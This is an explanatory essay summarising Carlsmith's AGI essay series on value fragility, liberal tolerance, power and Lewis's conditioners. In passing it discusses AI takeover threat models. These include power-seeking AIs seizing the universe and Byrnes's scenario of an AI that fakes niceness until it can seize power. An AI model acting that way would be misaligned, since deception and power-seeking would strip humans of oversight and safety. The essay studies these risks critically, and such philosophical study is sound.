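# Joe Carlsmith on liberalism, balance of power and control in "Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI"

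## The essays and the argument about AI that they examine

*Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* is a series of ten essays by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about how agents with different values should treat one another and about the ethics of seeking and sharing power. Carlsmith thinks people will face these old questions in new forms as AI systems grow more capable. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) He published the essays in 2024, starting in early January, and that October he condensed them into a lecture for a Stanford course on AI alignment, the work of making an AI's goals and behaviour fit what its makers, or people in general, want.

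Carlsmith holds a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford. When he wrote the series, he studied catastrophic risks from advanced AI at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. He had joined full-time at the start of 2019, as he recounts in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), and he did most of the writing on his website outside that job. He left at the end of October 2025 for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to Forethought's profile *Joe Carlsmith*, he works there on Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave.

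Much of the series concerns Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose writings did a great deal to establish AI risk as a subject. Carlsmith shares Yudkowsky's worry about AI and credits him, among others, with first making him worry about it. In the introduction to the series, *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024), he warns readers against treating the essays as a forecast, because whether advanced AI will kill people is a technical and empirical question that can't be settled by finding a philosophical outlook appealing. He also warns them against judging how dangerous AI is by what they think of Yudkowsky's philosophy. The essays examine a simplified story that Carlsmith finds in Yudkowsky's writings and in many conversations about AI. He is interested in where its ideas lead, even when Yudkowsky doesn't follow them there.

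### Deep atheism

In the second essay, *Deep atheism and AI risk*, Carlsmith uses "shallow atheism" to mean denying that a good and all-powerful God exists. "Deep atheism" goes further, to a basic mistrust of both nature and intelligence as sources of good outcomes.

The case against nature rests partly on observation. Wasp larvae eat caterpillars alive from the inside, and old elephants starve when their last teeth fall out. It also rests on an argument about what to expect before looking. If a good God had made everything, whatever exists would have some good behind it, visible or not. Without God, things can exist with no good behind them, and most ways of arranging matter are neither good nor bad. Carlsmith notes that this depends on what one values. Someone who shakes a box of sand hoping for a sandcastle will almost certainly be disappointed, while someone who wants only an absence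 of suffering will probably be content.

Intelligence is the less obvious target, because Yudkowsky has enormous faith in what it can do, including steer the world. But he thinks it only finds facts and works out means, and that the ends have to come from somewhere else. The standard example is the paperclipper, an imagined AI that values only paperclips and stands for any powerful agent whose goals are worthless by our standards. A paperclipper could master moral philosophy, know exactly what people mean by "good", and go on making paperclips.

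Moral anti-realism, the view that no moral truths hold independently of what agents value, underlies this part of the story. Carlsmith points out that few moral realists count on a clever enough machine to discover the moral truth and improve its behavior without any training, though their view leaves room for that hope. Many accept that an AI could know the moral truth and not care, much as people accept that they ought to give money away and then keep it. That version of realism leads to nearly the same forecast for AI as anti-realism, so this part of the story is compatible with a wider range of ethical views than one might expect.

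That leaves only the human heart to trust. Evolution, though cruel, gave people love, friendship and pleasure, and Yudkowsky sides with humanity for that reason. The practical conclusion is that people should take charge. Carlsmith borrows two terms from Chinese cosmology, yang for active control and yin for receptive letting-go. If nothing else will look after what you value, you have a reason for more yang, and throughout the series he worries that this reasoning has no obvious stopping point. He also thinks people reach this conclusion too quickly. Vigilance takes time and effort, and a person who follows the evidence may find that some parents, institutions or natural processes deserve trust.

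The third essay, *When "yang" goes wrong*, discusses power. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so capable agents tend to seek power whatever they want. If one AI also improves itself too quickly for anyone to check it, one agent or coalition may end up deciding what happens to all the matter within reach. Carlsmith writes that in the most abstract version of this picture, an agent is just a set of values plus an amount of power, and history is a contest between such agents. On this view, an AI winning would be bad because its values are wrong, not because it wants to rule. Yudkowsky would also like to "eat the galaxies", to fill them with living beings who can wonder at the world.

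Carlsmith thinks the risk of dangerous power-seeking is "disturbingly substantial", but he calls the claim that smart agents strongly converge on seeking power this way one of the weaker parts of the case. An agent whose satisfaction levels off as its resources grow has little to gain from a struggle for everything. An agent with short-term goals needs power only for a short time. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, gives the example of someone who cares most about winning the timed chess game in front of them and so has no reason to accumulate wealth. And an agent that would accept power if it took no effort and raised no ethical problem is very different from one trying to become dictator.

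### Why slightly wrong values might be worthless

The conclusion that even an AI with *nearly* human values would be a disaster also requires the fragility of value, the claim that a future optimized hard for slightly wrong values would be worth almost nothing. The idea goes back to Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He imagines minds that have almost everything humans care about but lack one thing. A mind without boredom replays a single perfect experience forever. A mind that values feelings but not their connection to anything real enjoys the sense of discovery without discovering anything. A third mind makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them.

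Three examples do not make a general law. The nearest thing to a general argument that Carlsmith could find goes by the name "extremal Goodhart", a variant of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. His version, in the fifth essay, *An even deeper atheism*, he offers as imprecise. Write U for what you really value and V for a slightly wrong copy of it. Among the options people ordinarily choose between, U and V go together: what scores well on one scores well on the other. A powerful optimizer searches a far larger space of options, including very strange ones, and out there the two come apart. Once they do, learning that some outcome has the highest possible V tells you nothing about its U. Your best estimate is then simply the average:

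E[U, given that V is at its maximum] ≈ E[U for a random outcome]

If a random arrangement of matter is worth about nothing to you, so is the best possible world by the lights of V.

Carlsmith uses classical and negative utilitarians as a test case, and they make a useful one. A classical utilitarian wants the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, while a negative utilitarian wants only the least suffering. They agree about most things in daily life. Both, for example, would count a drug that spares a patient ten units of pain as a gain of ten. But if each could remake the universe, the classical utilitarian would fill it with bliss, and the negative utilitarian would make sure that nothing in it could suffer. The surest way to do that is to leave nobody in it. The classical utilitarian would value that empty universe at zero, the same as a universe of paperclips.

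The example doesn't work in the other direction, though. A universe of pure bliss contains no suffering, so the negative utilitarian has little against it. For him zero is the best possible score, and most random universes also reach it because they have no one in them. Carlsmith (2024), in his August notes *Value fragility and AI takeover*, accepts that fragility can hold in only one direction, and that people whose ethics centres on preventing suffering are "comparatively fine" with a world of paperclips or rocks. So whether fragility holds has to be checked for each pair of value systems.

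A larger gap in the argument is the step where U and V diverge completely. Carlsmith acknowledges that someone needs to explain when and why this happens. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that it happens with the errors machine learning actually makes. She writes that one could equally call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a face. Yet image generators trained on photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, just as a person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom. A system that learns values from a large number of examples should make many small errors and few large ones.

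This is a strong reply to Yudkowsky's three examples, since each of them deletes a whole component of value, but it is weaker against extremal Goodhart. A face generator produces typical faces. It doesn't search every possible image for the most face-like one, and the problem is supposed to begin with that kind of search. Grace also asks for a concrete description of a set of values that is close enough to ours for training to produce it, yet catastrophic. She does not know of one. Carlsmith moves closer to her view in the August notes. He suggests that constant talk of paperclips biases the discussion, because paperclips are very far from human values. If we instead imagine an AI with a slightly skewed idea of helpfulness and honesty, it is much less clear how hard it would have to optimize before its behaviour diverged badly from what we want.

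### From AIs to other people, and then to oneself

The economist Robin Hanson had already objected that future humans may drift from our values just as AIs might. Carlsmith takes this further by pointing out that the extremal Goodhart argument applies to any two agents, human or AI, whose values differ slightly, if one of them can optimize without limit. If humans differ in their values, each of them may therefore be a paperclipper to the others.

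People's values plainly differ on the surface. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with an endlessly repeated perfect experience, or with life in an experience machine, both of which Yudkowsky counts as ruined futures. Many people also care most about themselves and their families. If Bob and Sally each want good things for themselves, their goals differ despite their shared biology.

The argument also assumes that different agents' values would not converge even after long reflection, and anti-realism supplies the reason. False beliefs lead to failed predictions, which correct them, but Yudkowsky holds that nothing comparable corrects a consistent set of values. His colleague Nate Soares expects the first artificial minds to be messy collections of makeshift parts, with final goals that depend on exactly how each mind puts those parts in order. Carlsmith replies that this describes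 human minds rather well. Even classical utilitarians, he argues, might disagree on reflection about the best kind of pleasure, and each faction would then see the others' paradise as no more valuable than paperclips.

People do have bodies, genes and upbringings in common, and they may well converge. In the January essay Carlsmith says only that nobody has shown this, and that a deep atheist ought to suspect wishful thinking. That is fair, but the claim that people would *not* converge is also an empirical guess. He is more careful in his August notes, where he separates the claim that slightly different values lead to very different futures from the claim that slightly different people end up with different values. Either could be true without the other, and you would need both to conclude that you would find your neighbour's ideal future worthless. Carlsmith's best guess is that the extreme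 form of the second claim is false.

Another possible reply is that people's appetites are limited. If a small share of the available resources satisfied everyone's wishes for themselves and their families, the rest could go to more impartial aims, on which people may agree more. In the simplest case, an agent that wants at least one paperclip would be fully satisfied with the ideal world of an agent that wants as many as possible. Carlsmith asks whether, if values that saturate make humans safe for one another, engineers could give AIs such values too. The reply may well be right, but it applies to AIs as much as to other humans.

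Alignment is so hard in this story partly because the standard is so high. Yudkowsky describes one kind of aligned AI as a "Sovereign" that people could safely let optimize all the galaxies, even though it would not accept any human attempt to stop it. Hardly any human would meet that standard, and Carlsmith concludes that alignment is in good part a problem about the balance of power. In his later essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, he grants that long-term goals that are not exactly right would, if pursued hard enough, leave a world roughly valueless to humans. But he argues that a safe AI does not need exactly right goals, because developers can aim for a system that follows instructions and refuses chances to seize power. He still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such refusals from alien minds smarter than we are.

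Grace draws a more cheerful conclusion from the same comparison between humans and machines. Grace argues that if people's values differ even after reflection, then "human values" covers a range of values, and an AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse, on average, than leaving the future to some human other than yourself. The comparison can therefore make one more afraid of people or less afraid of AIs, depending on how bad one thinks other people's ideal futures would be. Carlsmith believes that "tons of humans" would do far better than paperclips, both in sparing everyone's lives and in making the future a good place to live. In the August notes he adds that he would not be surprised if the ideal futures of various other people turned out, by his own considered standards, to be "pretty great". He reports these views as hunches and does not argue for them.

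Someone without those hunches can extend the argument without adding a premise. If small differences in values are enough to ruin everything, the only future worth having is one in which I rule, because only I have exactly my values. But my values may shift slightly tomorrow if I read a book, fall in love or have indigestion. Tomorrow's self would then be another agent who can't be trusted with control, so, as Carlsmith puts it, "this precise person-moment needs to become dictator."

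Carlsmith says explicitly that this is not Yudkowsky's view. He calls it a momentum in the ideas, which anyone who holds them has to stop somewhere, either by dropping or softening a premise or by adding some fact about how human beings turn out. He does not think stopping it is hard. The step to one's later self is the easiest to resist. Carlsmith expects that small variations on a single person would often reach the same values on reflection, in which case tomorrow's self wants what today's does. Grace thinks one person could plausibly reach several different sets of values, depending on accidents in how they reflected. But then today's self has a range of values to guard rather than one exact set, and a self that has read one more book most likely still falls within that range.

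## Liberal tolerance toward agents with different values

People already share a world with others whose ideal futures they might dislike, and they have found ways to do so that don't require anyone to become dictator. Carlsmith (2024) argues in *Being nicer than Clippy*, the sixth essay, that these ways should also guide how people treat AIs. (Clippy is a nickname for the paperclipper.) He loosely labels them "liberalism/niceness/boundaries". By liberalism he means the political philosophy of individual rights, tolerance and limited power.

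### Why better goals are not enough

Carlsmith argues that a utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible, and who has enough power, would have a reason to take people apart, since human bodies are surely not the most efficient way of turning matter into pleasure. The utilitarian could use their atoms for "hedonium", matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible. Replacing pleasure with some richer ideal doesn't remove this reason, because the people who happen to exist are unlikely to be the best use of their atoms on that ideal either. A rule against killing would protect them only if it held even when the stakes were very high. Some philosophers accept such rules but let them give way once enough good is at stake, and the value of galaxies full of hedonium could exceed almost any threshold they set.

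So an agent can have much better goals than the paperclipper and still kill everyone. Yudkowsky doesn't think people would behave this way. In an interview he asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by extremely slow aliens whose society Fridman would want to change. Yudkowsky granted that Fridman, being nice, would not simply slaughter them on his way out. He thinks this kind of niceness is specific to humans, or at least to evolved creatures, and that AIs won't have it by default.

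On Carlsmith's account, a nice agent gives other agents' preferences some weight for their own sake. If aliens don't want to die, that is a reason not to kill them, though something else might outweigh it. He distinguishes this from caring about their welfare, since what an agent wants and what is good for it can differ. Niceness also includes helping others on their own terms when this requires little sacrifice, and not enslaving or oppressing them. Yudkowsky fears creating paperclippers, and Carlsmith suggests that we try to be agents whom aliens would not fear in that way if they found that they were about to create us.

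Preference utilitarianism takes this much further and aims only at satisfying everyone's preferences. It appeals to moral anti-realists who dislike imposing their own arbitrary wishes on the world, because it replaces those wishes with a compromise among everybody's. Carlsmith rejects it because he thinks it has trouble with merely possible people, paperclippers and, above all, sadists. If only satisfying preferences matters, a sadist's wish to hurt someone counts in favour of letting him do it. A nice agent can give real weight to others' preferences without letting them determine everything it wants.

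RogerDearnaley, a commenter on the web forum LessWrong, where Carlsmith also posted the essay, objected that actual utilitarians are more tolerant than this. Nearly everyone wants to do as they please in their own home, so a sum of everyone's utility already includes personal freedom. This is a fair correction to the caricature, but it protects freedom only as long as freedom produces more total utility than the alternatives. That might no longer hold for an agent able to make trillions of happier minds from the same atoms.

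### Boundaries and other people's backyards

Boundaries, such as bodily autonomy, property and law, mark out what each agent may control. Many liberal norms protect these boundaries, so that nobody steals and people deal with one another by consent. A "meddling preference" is a preference about what someone else does within their own boundaries. Carlsmith uses neighbours as examples: Jim gets drunk in front of bad television, Alicia likes noise music, Maria has a stamp collection, Felipe is gay and Jason is a Mormon. A liberal will say that how they live is none of your business, even if you think some of them could spend their time better.

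Most theories of what makes a world good are meddling in this sense, because they rank whole worlds, including what happens in everyone's backyard. If you want to maximize total welfare or beauty, you will care how Jim spends his evenings. Carlsmith connects this with the philosopher Robert Nozick's objection that when a theory of justice demands a particular overall distribution, people who are left free will upset it.

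Private space has limits. Nobody may torture a child at home, and most people accept that some human rights abuses justify crossing a national border. Carlsmith points out that such interventions usually prevent another boundary violation inside the first boundary. He also notices that when Yudkowsky wants people to feel the pull of taking over an alien world, he gives the aliens something like factory farms, or has them eat their own conscious children, rather than making them merely dull. Carlsmith thinks that if Fridman woke up among peaceful paperclippers who never suffered, Fridman should mostly leave them alone, perhaps moving to another planet, and should not convert their factories to something he likes better. Digital minds will strain the idea of private space, since a person might one day be able to create suffering on a home computer, which Carlsmith would forbid as he forbids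 child abuse.

A commenter called tailcalled replied that boundaries matter less here than Carlsmith supposes. Parents decide what a child eats, send them to school and have them vaccinated, often against the child's will. These things differ from abuse mainly in whether they harm the child, and people often disagree about what counts as harm. The objection is a good one, because a liberal needs some account of harm, and of who can consent to what, before saying where anyone's boundaries lie.

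Carlsmith raises similar problems about property. He asks when something becomes someone's, whether wild animals have a right to their territory, and whether a government may tax rich paperclippers to help the many poor agents who want staples. He offers no theory to answer these questions, and he doesn't expect intelligent agents in general to arrive at the same rules. He claims only that people have *some* ethic of this kind, and that it leads to very different behavior from that of either a paperclipper or a utilitarian with unlimited power.

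### Two fears about AI

This ethic matters for AI because people who worry about misaligned AI usually fear two things at once. One fear is that AIs will kill people, steal their property and overthrow their governments. The other is that AIs' values will come to shape the future and leave it worthless. Carlsmith had already separated the two in the fourth essay, *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, while replying to Hanson, who accuses people with these fears of treating AIs as a hated out-group. Liberal norms treat the two fears very differently, although it is natural to combine them, since an AI with the right values would presumably cause neither outcome.

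Liberal societies have deep and robust norms against killing, theft and violent overthrow, and they permit unusually strong measures in defence against such acts. In Carlsmith's example, you may kill five people who break into your house to kill you if nothing else will save your life, but you may not run over five people in the road, even if you are dying and that is the only way to reach the hospital in time. The difference is that the people in the house are attacking you. AIs that tried to murder everyone would be attackers too, though Carlsmith adds that the moral story is complicated because humans would have created them, without adequate care and not always from admirable motives.

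If AIs kill nobody and break no laws but want different things from us, it is much less clear what a liberal may do to stop their values from steering the future.

### The humans who like paperclips

Carlsmith imagines people in place of misaligned AIs, while warning that he is "really, really not saying" such AIs will be like them. He describes a society much like our own, with the addition of a sect that arose in the 1960s. Its members are kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding, but they mainly want to use their own money to make paperclips. They keep them in neat stacks of boxes in their backyards, and the richer members own warehouses. At this stage Carlsmith sees no problem, at least by ordinary liberal standards, because making paperclips is a hobby like collecting stamps.

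Suppose the paperclip lovers are also smarter, more productive and better coordinated than nearly everyone else. They make other people richer and healthier, and every trade is voluntary, well informed and good for both sides. But their numbers, share of capital and political influence grow quickly, and analysts predict that within a few decades they will have more power than all other groups combined. Their rise breaks no liberal norms as Carlsmith describes them. He sets aside the worry that they might stop being so nice once nobody could stop them by stipulating that you somehow know they won't.

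Q Home, another commenter, asked how voluntary the trades were if everyone could see where they led and other groups objected. Each buyer consents, and liberal societies don't usually let outsiders veto a sale. But they do restrict some kinds of accumulation that involve no force or fraud, for instance through competition law, so a liberal could well object long before the paperclip lovers owned most of everything. Carlsmith says he is setting aside why the political order lets this happen.

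In the last stage, most of the resources anyone can reach go into paperclips. Everyone else keeps a secure backyard, extremely large by today's standards, where they can pursue love, art or fun. The paperclip piles contain no hidden suffering or slavery. Carlsmith thinks this would be "a catastrophic waste of potential". The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the reachable universe contains roughly twenty billion galaxies, and Carlsmith would much rather fill them with joy, understanding and love.

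Yet Carlsmith insists that it is a different kind of wrong from conquest. Distant galaxies do not belong to us in any meaningful sense. Competing for them is more like two countries racing to settle uninhabited land than one country invading the other, though he stresses that the land must really be uninhabited. We may compete hard, but we may not claim the right to violence that we would have against an invader, or become invaders ourselves to get the future we prefer. The more kinds of disagreement a society accepts as grounds for force, the more it will have either constant force or enforced sameness, and he suspects it would mostly use force to impose sameness.

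Carlsmith's argument seems right about when force is permissible, but his example of human paperclip lovers makes tolerance look easier than it would be in practice. The commenter oligo pointed out that such people would form rival sects, still care about friends and sex, and probably have descendants who lost interest in paperclips. An AI that only maximized paperclips would offer none of this reassurance. Slimepriestess argued that paperclips can also make tolerance look harder than it would be, because they are unusually boring. Real alien values might produce things we could partly admire, as someone who dislikes death metal can still appreciate its artistry.

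The argument also depends heavily on the stipulation that the powerful group will stay nice. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, noted that an agent with no attachment to norms can follow them for the sake of its reputation, then seize power once it can get away with it. Few humans can fake sincerity for years, but a patient AI might. He also wondered how one AI could prove to another that the code it shared was really its own. Carl Shulman, whom Carlsmith thanks in the essay, proposed a way around this. Two AIs could openly build a third from scratch, designed to carry out their bargain, and then hand over their resources to it in small alternating steps. The third AI could also check each side's secrets without passing them on. Wei Dai credited the idea to Tim Freeman. The proposal requires both parties to be able to inspect and understand the third AI, and humans dealing with much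 smarter systems might not be able to.

### A share in the future for AIs

If different values alone don't justify force, they may not justify exclusion from power either. Carlsmith tests this on coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as a goal for an extremely advanced AI that its makers know how to align. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would do what existing humans would want if they knew what it knows, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, and understood themselves perfectly. It would act only where most of these idealized people agreed. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, so the AI would prevent that, but it would let people choose their own pizza toppings.

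Yudkowsky thinks an AI's programmers should not have it extrapolate only their own wishes, partly because that would make them jerks to everyone else. Carlsmith finds this hard to square with a simple version of Yudkowsky's anti-realism, on which what the programmers would want after reflection is what is right for them. If they would value fairness after reflection, their extrapolated wishes will already include it. Carlsmith thinks there is an answer, because some choices can't be undone. A person who takes over the world to find out whether he should have done so may learn that he has already done wrong.

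Arbital's page gives three reasons for the process to include all humans but no other mammals. We might be wrong that other mammals matter in this way, and if they do, idealized humans will notice and act on it. Animals' extrapolated wishes might also be horrifying. And other mammals aren't sponsoring the project or in a position to oppose it, so they fall outside the obvious group on which everyone could agree. Arbital admits that the first two reasons would equally let the programmers leave out the rest of humanity, so the argument depends mostly on the third. Yet the proposal includes small children and uncontacted tribes, who can't support or oppose the project, on the grounds that ignoring them would be unkind and that they will be present in the future.

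Carlsmith imagines that many AIs already live alongside people when the programmers make their choice. These AIs are at least as intelligent as humans and deserve moral concern in their own right, but have very different values. Excluding them because they aren't human would be prejudice about species. If the reason is instead that their influence would make the future worse by our lights, it would also justify excluding many humans, and in the end everyone except the programmers. He concludes that such AIs should plausibly have a say. The criteria on Arbital's page support this conclusion more than one might expect, since these AIs will be present in the future and, unlike nonhuman mammals, could object to being ignored.

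The strongest reply came from Wei Dai, who wants to preserve the option of doing what is right. In his example, our descendants discover what really matters after studying moral philosophy for millions of years, but they have long since given away most of the universe, which they could have kept and shared later. Carlsmith answered that programmers could use the same argument to justify keeping all the power from the rest of humanity now and sharing it later if they decide on reflection that they should.

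Wei Dai then named two differences. First, programmers who refused to share power would provoke conflict, because other people would not trust them to reflect well or to give power back. The proposal to include all humans is partly meant to avoid taking power from anyone, whereas Carlsmith is discussing giving AIs power they don't yet have. Second, small groups working out morality alone have a poor record, because they become overconfident or get stuck. Humanity as a whole is arguably the only group that has kept making philosophical progress.

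These differences break the symmetry for AIs that have little power and no record of good moral thinking. They matter less in the case Carlsmith describes, where many capable AIs already share the world and might resist exclusion. Wei Dai also told another commenter that evidence of real philosophical progress by AIs would prompt a reassessment, so this part of the disagreement depends partly on what future AIs will be like.

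If every AI that deserves concern gets a share of influence, whoever can run the most copies will also get the most influence, a problem tailcalled raised about protecting AIs' boundaries. Carlsmith concedes that the details quickly become difficult, and he offers no rule for dividing up influence. Yudkowsky advised, at least in 2008, against creating such beings until people are much better prepared. Carlsmith agrees but fears that people will create them anyway.

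Inclusion would not mean accepting every value system. Yudkowsky worries that 90% of humanity might, even after reflection, want to own artificial people as slaves. Arbital describes a safeguard in which the extrapolated wishes of those who contributed to the project get a single yes-or-no vote on the result. If they reject it, the AI tries again without the parts of people's wishes that would disregard others if given the power. Carlsmith thinks liberals should refuse to tolerate differences such as slavery and torture, but not a desire for paperclips in one's own backyard.

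### AIs that may not be sentient

Carlsmith calls himself "unusually open" to tolerating and respecting even AIs that can't feel anything. He doubts that present concepts of consciousness are clear enough to justify the moral importance people give them. He imagines aliens who decide that humans don't count because we lack some special feature of *their* minds, and he thinks we would find this a poor reason to mistreat us. The parts of ethics that help agents with conflicting aims cooperate also don't obviously depend on what either side feels. Because the question is so confusing, he would rather include too many beings than too few.

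Paradiddle, a commenter, complained that this mixes two claims, first that we should be careful because an AI might be sentient for all we know, and second that an AI with no sentience at all could still deserve moral concern. Paradiddle found the second hard to make sense of. The complaint is fair. Carlsmith's appeal to caution supports only the first claim. His point about cooperation partly supports the second, since it shows why people might do well to make agreements with agents that feel nothing, but it shows less clearly why breaking such an agreement would wrong them. *Carl Shulman on the moral status of current and future AI*, a forum post, reports that Shulman also thinks preferences and goals may be enough for moral concern without consciousness. A reader of the post replied that consciousness may be what makes altruism worthwhile.

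Carlsmith still has to say which systems liberal tolerance should cover, because he doesn't want to give thermostats the vote. His best guess involves how agent-like and sophisticated a system is, and whether it would have made a good partner for cooperation in other circumstances. In a 2025 essay on the stakes of AI moral status, he gave more attention to the risk of including too much. He argued that saving two teddy bears from a fire instead of a child is not cautious, and that a future full of AI citizens might contain no consciousness because people had misunderstood what consciousness is. He remained sympathetic to precaution, but wanted people to estimate how likely an AI is to matter morally rather than just say that it might.

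Carlsmith doesn't think the argument about power depends on whether AIs are conscious, because a conscious paperclipper would still kill everyone and turn the galaxies into paperclips. He therefore assumes in the rest of the 2024 essay that the AIs are sentient, and asks what people would owe them.

### What minimal liberalism permits

Carlsmith acknowledges that liberalism isn't morally neutral, since forbidding slavery and torture while permitting paperclip-making is a moral position. He says that drawing such lines probably requires specifically human values, or at least values that not every agent has. That gives an agent who doesn't share those values less reason to accept liberalism, but the same is true of every other ethic if moral anti-realism is correct. Another commenter, xpym, defended liberalism more modestly, as the best way yet found to handle conflicts of values without war.

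Carlsmith's more serious concession is that a society could follow liberal norms in their most minimal form and still lose love, joy, beauty and even consciousness. These minimal norms require that people respect property, obey the law and pass laws democratically. He imagines a roughly libertarian world in which every sentient agent eventually dies, loses its property or falls behind in competition. By the end no sentient agents are left, although no one has broken a rule or violated anyone's boundaries.

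Carlsmith's example of humans who like paperclips avoids this outcome only because he stipulates that everyone else keeps a large, permanent backyard. A fuller liberalism might include such a guarantee, but minimal rules don't. Besides tolerating agents who don't care about love or joy, people who do care must have enough power to keep such things in existence. Carlsmith describes this as a need for some yang alongside the yin of tolerance. Keeping these things in existence may partly involve influencing what later people and AIs will want.

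## When shaping the values of future people or AIs is tyranny

Robin Hanson thinks people who worry about AI want far too much influence over future values. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that they want AIs "thoroughly brainwashed to love us", which we don't demand of most people or organisations. Our human descendants will differ from us too. Values have changed enormously over history, and Hanson thinks reasoning played only a modest part. He expects them to change faster in future, even without AI. Later generations will take over wealth and positions of power, perhaps violently, yet few people want to fix their grandchildren's values in advance.

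In another post, *Defy Your Neck-Hairs*, Hanson blames an instinct to fear whatever is unlike us. Evolution favours creatures that help their descendants, however strange, but our ancestors rarely had a chance to help distant descendants, so we have no instinct to do so. He calls AIs our "mind children", who would inherit our humour, stories and laws. He also doesn't think AIs need to love us for us to be safe. In an essay for Quillette, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he asks why working adults don't kill retirees and take their savings. He says an economist would answer that they mainly fear being punished, and becoming the next victims once such thefts begin. He expects similar incentives to restrain AIs.

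Carlsmith rejects the charge of prejudice. Yudkowsky and people like him care about the welfare of digital minds and don't mind that they run on silicon. Some differences, such as a liking for murder, do justify fear. Carlsmith also thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs will have humanlike values from the fact that companies will train them for human jobs. Laws that protect humans may stop working once AIs hold most of the hard power. A reader replied that Hanson also denies that AIs would form a single bloc. Clever people could perhaps overpower everyone else, but they don't think of themselves as a side, and an AI recruiting others for a coup would risk exposure with each one it approached. Another reader answered that this is reassuring only if many of the AIs are reliably aligned.

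Carlsmith takes the point about human descendants more seriously. But if their values will drift until we would find their world worthless, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to control human values *more*. Hanson's side can reply that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values. Carlsmith calls this a poor test, because almost everyone, including beings who wanted to maximize suffering, would be glad that whatever produced them didn't produce someone else. He would rather ask whether the Greeks themselves, on reflection, would be glad they hadn't fixed our values. If argument could have convinced Aristotle that slavery is wrong, he would have made a mistake by his own standards if he had prevented its abolition. Hanson can't easily use this answer, since he thinks reasoning had little to do with the change in values.

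Hanson does care where culture goes. In an interview with Daniel Faggella, he warned that humanity is losing the adaptive capacities that once made civilizations robust. Carlsmith admits that controlling the values of human successors still makes him uncomfortable, and he thinks work on AI alignment should prompt the same discomfort. He turns to C. S. Lewis to try to explain this discomfort.

### Lewis's conditioners

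In his 1943 lectures *The Abolition of Man*, Lewis defends an objective morality, which he calls the Tao and believes the great human traditions share. He argues that what we call humanity's power over nature is really some people's power over others. For example, people who control aeroplanes can refuse to sell others a seat or can bomb them. Earlier generations also gain power over later ones, because they shape the world and the minds of their descendants. If one generation ever learns to make its descendants want whatever it chooses, everyone born afterwards will be subject to its power, however advanced their technology. Lewis calls the few people who would hold this power the conditioners.

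Teachers have always tried to shape the young, but Lewis says a traditional teacher passed on a morality that bound the teacher as well. The conditioners think of morality as a natural phenomenon that they can manufacture, so it doesn't bind them. Lewis compares the traditional teacher to an old bird teaching young birds to fly, and the conditioners to a poultry-keeper who raises birds for purposes the birds can't know. A Roman father who tells his son that it is noble to die for one's country is sharing what he takes to be the truth if he believes it himself, but spreading propaganda if he merely finds it useful for his son to believe it.

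Lewis argues that the conditioners can't appeal to duty either, because they have to decide whether people should keep a sense of duty at all. Once they have dismissed every motive that claims to be justified, they have only their impulses left, and he doubts that these will be kind. What they want will depend on heredity, digestion and the weather, and so will what everyone after them wants. Lewis concludes that without a moral law above both rulers and ruled, all rule is tyranny and everyone who obeys is a slave.

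In *On the abolition of man* (2024), the seventh essay, Carlsmith argues that AI could put people now alive in roughly this position. It might speed up science so much that one generation could fix the values that guide the future for a very long time. People who work on alignment already treat values as something engineers can shape, and many of them are anti-realists. The programmers who set up coherent extrapolated volition would look a lot like conditioners. A worldwide democratic process would include many more people, but still only a tiny fraction of those who had to live with the result. Refusing to choose the AIs' values would not solve the problem, at least on Yudkowsky's view, because careless or profit-driven training would produce AIs that kill us.

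Carlsmith thinks that if an objective morality (Lewis's "Tao") exists, Lewis is right to worry, because people who stopped looking for it could make something terrible of the future. Carlsmith leans towards anti-realism but suspects he is less sure of it than most people on LessWrong. He objects that Lewis barely considers what to do if there is no Tao. The claim that we would be tyrants without the Tao is not evidence that it exists.

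Lewis's argument would also condemn far more people than the conditioners. Whatever an anti-realist father teaches his son about dying for his country, he is acting on his own preferences. He can't avoid this by finding out what the boy really values and teaching only that, because a small child has few settled values. To avoid tyranny in Lewis's sense, anti-realists would have to give up ordinary parenting, as well as friendship and art. Carlsmith takes this as a sign that Lewis's idea of tyranny is too broad.

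### Creating Bob and rewriting Alice

Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants only to maximize paperclips. You can instead divert it to a button that will create Bob, who loves joy and beauty and would very much want to exist. If you divert the boulder, you decide what the next person will value, but you haven't broken into Alice's house while she slept and altered her brain. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that we almost always influence future generations in this way, because our choices change which people come to exist.

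Bob's gladness supports this reply less than it might seem to, because almost everyone is glad of whatever produced them. Carlsmith dismissed the example of the Greeks for the same reason. It matters more that you have overridden nobody's existing wishes. Carlsmith admits that it may be hard to build a consistent ethics even on this distinction. It treats replacing a person's values, which is a little like killing the person, as very different from never creating that person, and Parfit showed how much trouble such distinctions cause.

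### Whether Bob is free

Lewis could still call Bob a slave because someone else decided what Bob would want. So Carlsmith adds a machine that can make either paperclips or joy, and whoever you create will get the machine. You create Bob because you know he will use it to make joy. Carlsmith says Bob is as free as any of us. He can think for as long as he likes, nobody is threatening him, and he could make paperclips if he wanted to.

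This is compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even if earlier causes fully explain it. Suppose you learned today that some powerful being had created you because you would pursue the goals you now have. You could still quit your job or join the circus, because your brain and circumstances would be the same as yesterday. Carlsmith concludes that a maker's freedom doesn't reduce Bob's.

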